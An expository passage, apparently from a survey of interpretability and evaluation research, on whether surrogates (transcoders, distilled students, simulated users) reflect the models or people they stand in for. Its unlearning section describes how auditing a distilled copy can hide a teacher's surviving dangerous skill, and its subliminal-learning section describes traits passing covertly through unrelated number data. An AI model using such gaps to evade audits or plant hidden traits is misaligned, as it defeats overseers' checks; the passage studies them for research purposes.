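In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learned almost exactly the original's units. Olah then made 5 percent of the training examples identical. The repeated example, p, had ones in the first three places and zeros everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds specifically to p and outputs p:

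p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

where p·x is the sum of the first three numbers, and λ and b are constants that the transcoder learns. The original has no such feature, since it treats p like any other list.

Training penalizes the transcoder for having many active features, so it favors this one. The original's method needs three active units to handle p, one for each 1, while the new feature handles p alone. Olah found that such features depend on the product of how often the example repeats and how strong the penalty is.

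The transcoder's outputs can match the original's perfectly on p, so a fidelity test on p would not reveal that the two compute them differently, but a small change to the input does. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2, and the transcoder's other features stay off near p. On p, the new feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, and the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), matching the original. If the first input drops to 0.8, the original returns (0.8, 1, 1). The new feature's activation falls to 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, so the transcoder returns (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), because each of its three outputs depends on all three inputs.

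Olah's proposed remedy compares these dependencies directly. A layer's Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output changes for a small change in each input. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are:

| | Original | Transcoder with the extra feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the squared differences between the two tables to the training penalty. Here six entries differ by 1, which adds 6. Calculating whole Jacobians for a large model would take an enormous amount of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors takes little and gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the extra feature, but some of the remaining features were still slightly off.

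This remedy can fail, because a transcoder could match the Jacobian by adding features with large weights that are barely active, which would improve the score without improving the explanation. Exact matching may also be undesirable in real models, because they spread many features over the same neurons, which blurs the Jacobian. Olah describes the results as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in them. The note shows that a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original model doesn't use, but not how often this happens in language models.

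Training transcoders on single layers also limits how far their computation can differ from the model's, because they must reproduce the model's state after every layer. Olah remarks that two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably have to be the same program. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model uses cross-layer transcoders, which are less constrained because their features read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later ones. A feature in an early layer can therefore supply a result that the original model computes in several steps, as happened in the toy model of Boolean logic.

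The most direct check is to intervene in the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they suppressed features for the final digits in addition. Researchers can use a transcoder to choose which internal state to change and predict the result. If the original model responds differently, the prediction was wrong, however well the transcoder reproduced the original's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the fidelity of such surrogates among the field's open problems.

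### Modular addition and levels of description

Researchers with full access to two networks may still disagree about whether the networks use the same mechanism. The best-known case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Small networks trained on this task place each number on a circle but differ in how they combine two numbers.

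Some use an algorithm known as the clock. If w is the angle between neighboring numbers, the network represents a by the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b by (cos wb, sin wb). It multiplies these coordinates to add the two angles, for example with the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

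*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that other networks use an algorithm called the pizza. They average the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle, and use the midpoint's direction. On a clock face, the points for 2 and 4 are at 60 and 120 degrees, so their midpoint is at 90 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 180 degrees, the position of 6. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, but the pizza only needs absolute values, which ReLU units calculate easily.

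The two algorithms also give different scores. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza's score for answer c as

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center of the circle. For 2 + 4 it is cos 30°, or about 0.87. For 0 + 6 it is cos 90°, or 0, because the two points are on opposite sides and their midpoint is the center, which has no direction. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently.

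A clock network and a pizza network can therefore give the same top answer for every pair of numbers while their scores follow different patterns. Here, outputs do help to distinguish the two mechanisms if the analyst can see the scores and is already considering both algorithms.

In 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argued that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders on division by 3 and 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3, for example, the number must be 8. The networks add numbers that wrap around at 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by, but their neurons do something similar. One group of neurons in a pizza network goes through 15 cycles in 59 numbers, so a neuron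 that responds strongly to one number also responds to numbers about four away (59/15 ≈ 3.93). This group therefore supports a set of answers roughly four apart. Other groups support answers with other spacings, and the correct answer is the one the groups have in common.

The researchers found this pattern in a published pizza network and a clock network. After they relabeled the inputs to the pizza network's neurons, its responses looked almost identical to those of simpler networks.

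Both accounts can be true, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Clock and pizza networks compute the same sums, and on the 2025 account they also narrow down the answer in the same way. They differ in how each group of neurons combines the two inputs. An analyst who studies a clock network as a surrogate for a pizza network could reasonably expect that disabling a group would remove one source of evidence about the answer in both networks. But the analyst would be wrong to expect the pizza network to answer 2 + 4 and 0 + 6 with equal confidence.

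The 2023 work established, by running the MLP in a pizza network on every possible input, that the MLP doubles the angle, but it did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* set out to explain that step. Two pizza networks that match at every level described so far might still differ at this finer level, with MLPs that double the angle in different ways.

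## Using a distilled model as evidence about its teacher

The clock and pizza networks came from separate training runs, whereas a distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs. Distillation pushes the student to answer as the teacher does, but whether the student also acquires the teacher's mechanism depends on its starting weights, its size, and what else its developers train it to match. Because the student is distilled from the teacher, people readily treat it as a smaller copy that is easier to analyze, and study it for that reason.

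### The distillation loss

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, set out the standard method. For each input, teacher and student both calculate a logit zᵢ for every possible output. The developer divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 when T is 1, and about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06 when T is 2. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks unlikely outputs. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

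loss = average over training inputs of D(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

where D is the KL divergence. Nothing in this loss refers to the teacher's activations. A developer who cannot obtain the probabilities can train the student on text that the teacher has written, which contains even less information about the teacher.

Many students don't match even the outputs. Haskins and Adams cite a 2021 study by Stanton and co-authors in which students could fail to match their teachers' distributions despite being large enough to do so, because the loss was hard to minimize. Later results are mixed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) brought the loss close to zero for small students with the same architecture as their teachers. DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student of the twelve-layer GPT-2, matches its teacher much less closely. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi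 and Sumanathilaka (2026) measured a perplexity of 11.5 for the teacher and 17.6 for the student on simple stories. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts text as badly as a random choice among ten tokens. Perplexity measures accuracy rather than fidelity to the teacher, but a student that matched its teacher's distribution would have the same perplexity.

### What DistilGPT-2 kept from GPT-2

Haskins and Adams compared the circuits that GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 use to continue a count. Their prompts consist of phrases like "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." and stop where the next number belongs. The correct number's logit exceeded that of the last number in the prompt by an average of 6.12 in GPT-2 and 3.75 in DistilGPT-2. Differences of these sizes make the correct number about 450 times as likely as the repeated one in GPT-2 and about 43 times as likely in DistilGPT-2.

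To find each circuit, the team took these steps:

1. Replace the output of one attention head or MLP with its average over prompts with scrambled numbers.
2. Keep the component if this lowers the logit difference by at least 20 percent.
3. Repeat this layer by layer, backward and then forward through the model.
4. Test the connections between the remaining components in a similar way.

With everything else disabled, each circuit kept about 80 percent of its model's logit difference. Disabling only the circuit pushed the difference slightly below zero in both models. The team then worked out what each important head does from its attention patterns, and checked this by copying activations from normal runs into scrambled ones. The table gives the change in logit difference after disabling each head, with layers and heads counted from 0:

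| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records the previous number at each position | layer 1, head 5: −28% | no counterpart |
| Detects the numbers | layer 4, head 4: −33% | layer 2, head 4: −88% |
| Carries the numbers to the last word | layer 7, head 11: −42% | layer 3, head 11: −73% |
| Finds the next number | layer 9, head 1: −35% | layer 4, head 1: −78% |

The student also seems to have merged two of GPT-2's MLPs into one. GPT-2's layer 9 and layer 10 MLPs both help to calculate the next number, and the student's layer 4 MLP resembles each of them (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). The student has no close counterpart to GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, which pushes GPT-2 towards repeating the last number, so disabling it slightly improves GPT-2's answers.

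An analyst who had only DistilGPT-2 would get the outline of GPT-2's method right but miss two of its parts, and would expect the loss of a single head to damage GPT-2 far more than it does. Some of that difference arises because DistilGPT-2 starts from a smaller value. Losing the head that carries the numbers causes a drop of about 2.5 logits in GPT-2 and about 2.7 in DistilGPT-2. The gap is wider for the detecting head (2.0 against 3.3) and for the head that finds the next number (2.1 against 2.9).

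Faumi and Sumanathilaka point out that DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it with every other layer of GPT-2, not with random weights. All three matched heads in the table have the same number within their layer in both models, and they sit at the same relative depth. If the student had learned these roles from scratch, any of the twelve heads in a layer could have ended up with them, and the chance of all three head numbers matching would be 1 in 1,728. The resemblance therefore probably comes from the copied layers rather than from distillation, which makes DistilGPT-2 poor evidence about students that start from random weights and learn only from outputs.

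Haskins and Adams repeated parts of their study on two other teacher-student pairs. In BERT and its student DistilBERT, disabling the number-detecting head lowered the logit difference by 7 percent in the teacher and 100 percent in the student. Disabling one pair of MLPs lowered the logit difference by 77 percent in the teacher but only 5 percent in the student, even though the MLPs' activations were very similar (cosine similarity 0.93). Similar activations evidently don't guarantee that two components matter equally. However, BERT and DistilBERT are a weak test of matched behavior because both count badly, and on a larger sample DistilBERT slightly preferred the wrong number.

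The third pair was Llama-3.1-8B and a student, Minitron, whose developers had removed half of the teacher's 32 layers before distilling. The student counted slightly better than its teacher. Disabling one component lowered the logit difference by an average of 2.2 percent in the student and 0.84 percent in the teacher. Some increase is expected when the task is spread over half as many components, but the average more than doubled. On factual questions, components whose removal caused a drop of more than 10 percent made up 1.89 percent of the student and 0.66 percent of the teacher. Because every layer has 32 heads and an MLP, that is ten components in the student and seven in the teacher, a smaller contrast than the percentages suggest.

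Tracing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic alignment score:

A = average of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

The average covers the teacher's components, each paired with the most similar student component. S is the similarity of their activations, and I_T and I_S are their influence on the task, scaled from 0 to 1. On counting in words ("four, five, six"), the GPT-2 pair scored 0.94, even though GPT-2 favored the right word and DistilGPT-2 a wrong one. The score was probably high because most components have almost no influence in either model, and the formula treats each such pair as agreeing on influence. Haskins and Adams are right that similar performance does not guarantee similar internals, but a high score is also weak evidence of similar internals if it stays high when the student can't do the task.

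In October 2026, Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the same two models on other tasks. One was the name task that He and colleagues also used, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. GPT-2 chose correctly 94.8 percent of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The team found no head in the student that performed the function of the teacher's name-copying heads. The outputs differ too much for this to be an example of different mechanisms producing matching outputs, but it does show that a student can write fluent text and still fail at a task its teacher does well.

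The two models behave more alike on the team's other task. Given a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 assigned such numbers a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT-2 assigned them 0.750. GPT-2 relies on head 1 in layer 9 for the comparison, and that head's attention pattern has a correlation of 0.945 with that of the student's head 1 in layer 4. The team describes this as the student actively remapping the mechanism into its smaller number of layers. But the same two heads find the next number in the counting task, so inheritance is again the simpler explanation.

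The correlation would not be enough by itself, because on the name task some student heads had attention patterns that correlated at up to 0.78 with those of the teacher's name-copying heads, but these student heads did not favor the right name. For the year comparison, Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found that the matched head and nearby MLPs contribute directly to the student's correct answers.

### Two students of the same oracle

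Lee and colleagues separated the effect of a student's training outputs from the effect of its starting weights. They were studying unlearning, which aims to remove a skill from a trained model. In each of two experiments, they trained a reference model that had the skill and an oracle that had never learned it:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Skill to keep | English | addition and subtraction |
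| Skill to remove | Korean | multiplication and division |
| Training of the reference model | English and Korean | all four operations, with English text |
| Training of the oracle | English only | addition and subtraction, with more English text |

In the language experiment, both models had 100 million weights. The reference model saw a billion tokens of each language, and the oracle saw only the billion English ones. An unlearning method that worked perfectly would turn the reference model into something like the oracle. The team then proceeded as follows:

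1. Start one student from the reference model's weights and another from random weights.
2. Train both to match the oracle's probabilities, on material for both skills, until the KL divergence is close to zero.
3. Train both students and the oracle for 500 steps on the skill to remove, at several learning rates.
4. At each step, record the best performance that any learning rate has reached.

The student that started from the reference model relearned the missing skill quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The first student was faster at every learning rate in both experiments.

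Before relearning, the two students gave almost the same outputs, even on Korean text. They had the same architecture and received the same further training, so the difference in relearning speed must come from their weights. Something useful for Korean had survived in the first student without noticeably affecting its outputs, which therefore didn't reveal how little training it needed to improve. A surrogate can support conclusions about how much training the original would need to improve only if it reproduces the original's inactive parts as well as its outputs.

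Fragments of a Korean model, such as features for common syllables, might be enough to speed up relearning, so fast relearning does not mean that the weights held a complete one. The match with the oracle was also close rather than exact, so a tiny difference in outputs may have remained. Still, an analyst who saw only the outputs and had no reason to suspect Korean would probably have missed it.

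Using a student to learn about its teacher risks a different error. Suppose a developer suppresses a dangerous skill in a large model, and an auditor checks whether the skill is gone by retraining a distilled copy. In a very similar experiment, Lee and colleagues suppressed unwanted skills in their reference models with three existing unlearning methods, then distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized student. The teachers relearned the skills quickly, but the students took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as models trained without the skills. An auditor who tested only the student could wrongly conclude that the teacher was safe.

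The team also tried starting points between these extremes. They damaged the suppressed model's weights before distilling it back into shape:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights, β sets their scale, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher, and at α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. More damage made the removed skill harder to relearn but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 percent as much computation to produce. The share of the teacher's weights that a student starts with therefore strongly affects how well its response to retraining predicts the teacher's.

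### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also learn more from its teacher than its training data appear to contain. Alex Cloud and co-authors reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then train a student on the rest without mentioning cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training.

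Cloud and co-authors explained this with a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the theorem shows that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's own weights, even if the outputs don't concern the trait.

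A calculation for very small changes illustrates the reason. Let both models start at the same weights, and let the teacher's training on the trait change them by d. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then change by about Jd, where the Jacobian J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. Multiplying this step by d gives

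d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the trait has no effect on the outputs for these inputs.

Suppose the models have two weights and one output, with d = (1, 2) and J = (1, 1). The teacher's output rises by 3, the student steps in the direction (3, 3), and the product of that step with d is 9. A student with other starting weights might have J = (1, −1). To match that rise of 3, it would step in the direction (3, −3). The product with d would then be −3, so the student would move away from the teacher.

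The theorem thus guarantees alignment when the teacher and student share an initialization, but it doesn't rule out transfer when they don't. Cloud and co-authors found no transfer between independently initialized models in their experiments, which suggested that shared initialization might be necessary.

Two papers from 2026 dispute when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues attribute it to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to train large models. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it:

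W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α scales it. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights and a rank of 8, B and A together contain 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix. The team's main student, Qwen2.5-7B, acquired a preference for cats best at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64, but never acquired one for dolphins. Before training, 8.9 percent of its answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the share was 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights instead.

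The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that had accompanied every training example. The same rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 13 percent of answers when the team left it out. With the prompt in place, switching the correction on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, with plain gradient descent. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. For each pair, they counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

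| Pythia teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

These results refute the claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA with a clear counterexample. They are compatible with the finding that rank mattered a great deal in Qwen, a much larger chat model. Plain gradient descent also needed a far higher learning rate than the usual method, so failing to find the effect under one set of training settings is weak evidence that it never occurs under full training.

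Transfer does not require shared starting weights either, though they made it much stronger in Pythia. In OLMo, another family of models, they gave no advantage once the training data differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, so these results may overstate how much transfer would happen in practice.

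The training data may also be more related to the trait than they look. Tang and colleagues built new number sequences that copied only how often the biased teacher used each number. Training on these sequences preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In other experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, and these probabilities covered animal names even when the text mentioned none. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

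A student's new preference is imprecise evidence of its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colors, animals or cities to prefer and measured how much the student's log-probability rose for all 30. If the probability of "emerald" rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and that of "green" from 0.10 to 0.30, their gains are ln 2 and ln 3, so green has gained more. In 75 percent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. That answer often belonged to the same group, as green and emerald do. A student's new preference for green is therefore some evidence that its teacher prefers a greenish color, but it doesn't show which one. Zhao and Zhong used only students that started from the same weights as their teachers.

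A student that acquires no preference is even weaker evidence about its teacher. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different points in Pythia's original training. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, teachers from very early in training passed a preference on to much later students. Very early students acquired almost no preference from later teachers, even though those teachers had stronger preferences than the early ones.

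### Training the student to match internal parts

If training on outputs doesn't determine the student's mechanism, a developer with access to the teacher's internals can add them to the loss. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) did this with Llama 3 models, using a teacher with 8 billion weights and students with 1 and 3 billion. It used two tasks whose circuits other researchers had already studied. In one, a model reads which object is in which box and then completes a sentence such as "Box C contains the". In the other, the model must say where a character believes an object is after someone moved it while she was away.

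Their method first pairs heads in the two models by what happens to accuracy when the team disables each head. It then trains the paired student heads to reduce

loss = task loss + λ · Σ (1 − CKA)

The sum runs over the pairs of heads, and λ sets its weight. CKA, the similarity measure from the tests of convergence, is 1 for a perfect match. These were the accuracies for the larger student, with training limited to the heads in its circuit:

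| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Answers and matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The pairing matters, since random pairs made the student worse than no training. But it is a crude guide to what a head does. The formula compares both models with the student's baseline, so it pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy. A student head whose removal lowers accuracy from 0.72 to 0.70 would match a teacher head whose removal lowers it from 0.85 to 0.70, although removing the teacher head does far more damage. Even two heads that affect accuracy equally might have different functions. The team describes the pairing as heuristic.

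Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that higher accuracy doesn't establish that the mechanism transferred, so they examined the smaller student on new box prompts. The average CKA of the matched heads had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. The loss rewarded higher CKA, so the increase mainly shows that the training generalized to new prompts.

Two other results are more informative because the loss did not reward them directly. In the teacher, certain heads attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. The share of attention that the matching student heads gave to the correct object rose during training from 37 to 56 percent, compared with 44 percent after training on answers alone. When heads were ranked by their causal effect on the answer, the correlation between the student's and teacher's rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared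 with 0.27 after training on answers alone. This is decent evidence that the student's circuit had become more like the teacher's, though with a correlation of 0.55 the two could still differ substantially.

A teacher's activations can be similar to a student's and still be useless to the student. In *OPMD*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) converted a teacher's internal states to the student's format and copied them into the student partway through its computation. The copied states could badly disrupt the student's answers when the conversion was trained to match the student's own states as closely as possible, but they improved the answers when it was trained to produce good ones.

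Shi and colleagues therefore have students learn from states that the student's later layers can use. On competition mathematics, this raised one student's score from 14.5 to 39.1 percent, while training on outputs alone raised it to 35.3 percent. The student's teacher scored 66.1 percent. The method may well be a better way to train students, but because it adapts the teacher's states to the student's existing computation, better scores are no reason to think the student now has the teacher's circuit.

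A more convincing test would make the same interchange intervention in both models. Suppose one prompt puts the keys in Box C and another puts the phone there. Copying the relevant heads' outputs from the second run into the first should change the teacher's answer from "keys" to "phone". Copying the matched heads' outputs in the student should have the same effect, even when the prompts use objects and wording absent from its training. Copying other heads' outputs should not. If copying only half of the heads changes the teacher's answer on only some prompts, the student's answer should change on the same ones. The student should also do better on these tests than one distilled from outputs alone; otherwise, the extra loss has not helped.

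Even a student that passed might not respond to further training as its teacher would. To check, the researchers would have to train both further, as Lee and colleagues did. All of these tests require the teacher's weights. The student may still save work afterwards because a smaller model is easier to examine in detail, but only for the circuits that the researchers have compared with the teacher's.

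## Using simulated users in place of people

When a language model plays the user in an evaluation, it stands in for a human population, and researchers can compare the two only through what people say and do. With a distilled model, by contrast, researchers can check the student against its teacher's weights. People also differ, so a simulator that resembles one group may be a poor match for another.

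Developers use simulated conversations to draw conclusions about:

1. how often an AI agent will succeed with people;
2. why it succeeds or fails with them;
3. how people would respond to a change, such as a new version of the agent or a higher price.

To forecast success rates, a developer only needs simulated conversations to succeed as often as real ones, whatever produces the simulated users' replies. To explain failures, the developer needs them to fail for the same reasons as real ones. To predict the effect of a change, the developer needs simulated users to respond to it as people would.

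### A customer-service task in τ-bench

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The simulator receives an instruction that describes the customer and the goal, which the agent never sees. The agent has the company's policies and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. A run goes like this:

1. The simulator writes the customer's next message.
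2. The agent looks something up, changes an order or replies.
3. The two continue until the simulator ends the conversation.
4. A program checks that the database is in the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer all the required information. The agent scores 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

A person can take the simulator's place while everything else stays the same. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 adults in the United States role-play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, for 495 conversations, and the participants then rated the agent. The team also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, and the agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

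For the air purifier, GPT-4o as the customer needed three turns and the human participant needed eight. The agent asked each for a name and ZIP code, and for the order number if they had it. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person typed only a name and a ZIP code.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of similarity into a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100:

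USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 · (1 − ECE)] / 6

D1 covers communication style, D2 how much information users give and how early, D3 their questions and hedging, and D4 signs of trouble such as anger, accusations and changes of plan. Each of these four averages several scores of the form

score = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, which gives a score of 7.

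Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users, averaged across the five difficulty levels into which the team sorted the tasks.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

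Success rates make up only a sixth of the index, so it can mislead someone who cares only about them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as between human groups, but it scored 60.3 on the index because it wrote so differently from people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 despite a higher ECE of 0.172. The difference in ECE changes the index by only 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the components separately.

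### How often agents succeed with people

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of the tasks when working with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with some, so a developer who relied on those simulators would overestimate how well it works with people. It did worse than with people when paired with four simulators fine-tuned to resemble users or human conversation. The team attributes these lower success rates to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

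Seshadri and colleagues looked at errors on tasks of different difficulty. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 5 out of 5. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks with the same agent.

The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with American participants, compared with a simulated average across the six levels that is 50 percent by construction. The overall error looks small because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled, but the gap at each level averaged 15.1 percentage points. On tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time. On tasks that succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0 percent of the time.

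Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the team selected them. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20 percent, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of these tasks probably looked harder than they were. The team compared the results from human users with those same five runs, not with fresh ones. Luck is a less likely explanation for the error on the moderate tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on 67.8 percent of all retail tasks with a simulated user, so fresh runs of tasks in the 60 percent group would probably give a slightly higher figure, even further from the result with human users. With three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could change the results considerably.

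The results also varied between groups:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
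| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The dialect gap remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the team recruited only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and only White speakers of the other dialect, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest age group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

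A single simulated success rate cannot match real rates of 50.6 percent in one group and 39.4 percent in another. The result depends on the choice of participants, just as a comparison of two models depends on the query distribution, so a simulator validated on one population needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

τ-bench also defines success somewhat differently from customers. In the larger study, participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program scored 0 to be successful, and 33 percent of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partly successful. Even a simulator with a perfect ECE would therefore predict the program's score rather than customers' satisfaction.

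Language models are poor substitutes for people in giving those satisfaction ratings. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did by 55 percent of the scale. It also overstated the participants' willingness to use the agent again, and judged task completion slightly more harshly than they did.

### Why agents succeed or fail

Zhou and colleagues attribute the inflated success rates to the simulators' cooperativeness, which makes the agent's job easier. This is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it, because simulators differ from people in many other ways.

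Deliberately changing the simulator's behavior is a better test. The team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks. The share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But the share of turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent, and the ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with narrower instructions. Telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the calibration gap for some groups where it had been large. Manner therefore seems to affect the agent's results, but making a simulator sound more human does not reliably make the agent's success rates with it more accurate.

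D4 is also weak evidence about how users react to the agent's mistakes, because it counts angry or accusatory words in all of a user's turns, not just the turns that follow a mistake. To measure reactions to mistakes, someone would first have to mark where the mistakes occur.

Seshadri and colleagues examined failures directly. They read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

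| Failed conversations with | Agent responsible | User responsible | Both responsible | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| People | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

A developer who studied only simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's own mistakes, but with real users it may be more urgent to help people who give unclear or incomplete requests. So a simulator could predict the agent's failure rate correctly and still mislead the developer about the causes.

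The human figures need some caution too, because the participants were only playing customers. Someone paid to act out a luggage exchange may forget which color the instructions specified, while a real customer who wants a red set probably won't. Some failures the team attributed to users could therefore come from role-playing. Even so, the participants are much closer surrogates for real customers than a language model is.

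People and simulated users also differ outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, all about planning trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a skill. People more often worked towards a plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The two groups were similar in whether they explored one topic deeply or several in turn, and in how useful the conversations were. Some of the differences may come from the study's setup, because the people had 79 tasks and talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users had 22 tasks and talked only to GPT models.

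### Simulators trained on real users

Most simulators are assistants instructed to act like a customer. A developer can instead train a model on what users wrote. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tarek Naous and co-authors took 384,000 human conversations with assistants and reversed the roles, so that their model learned to produce the human side.

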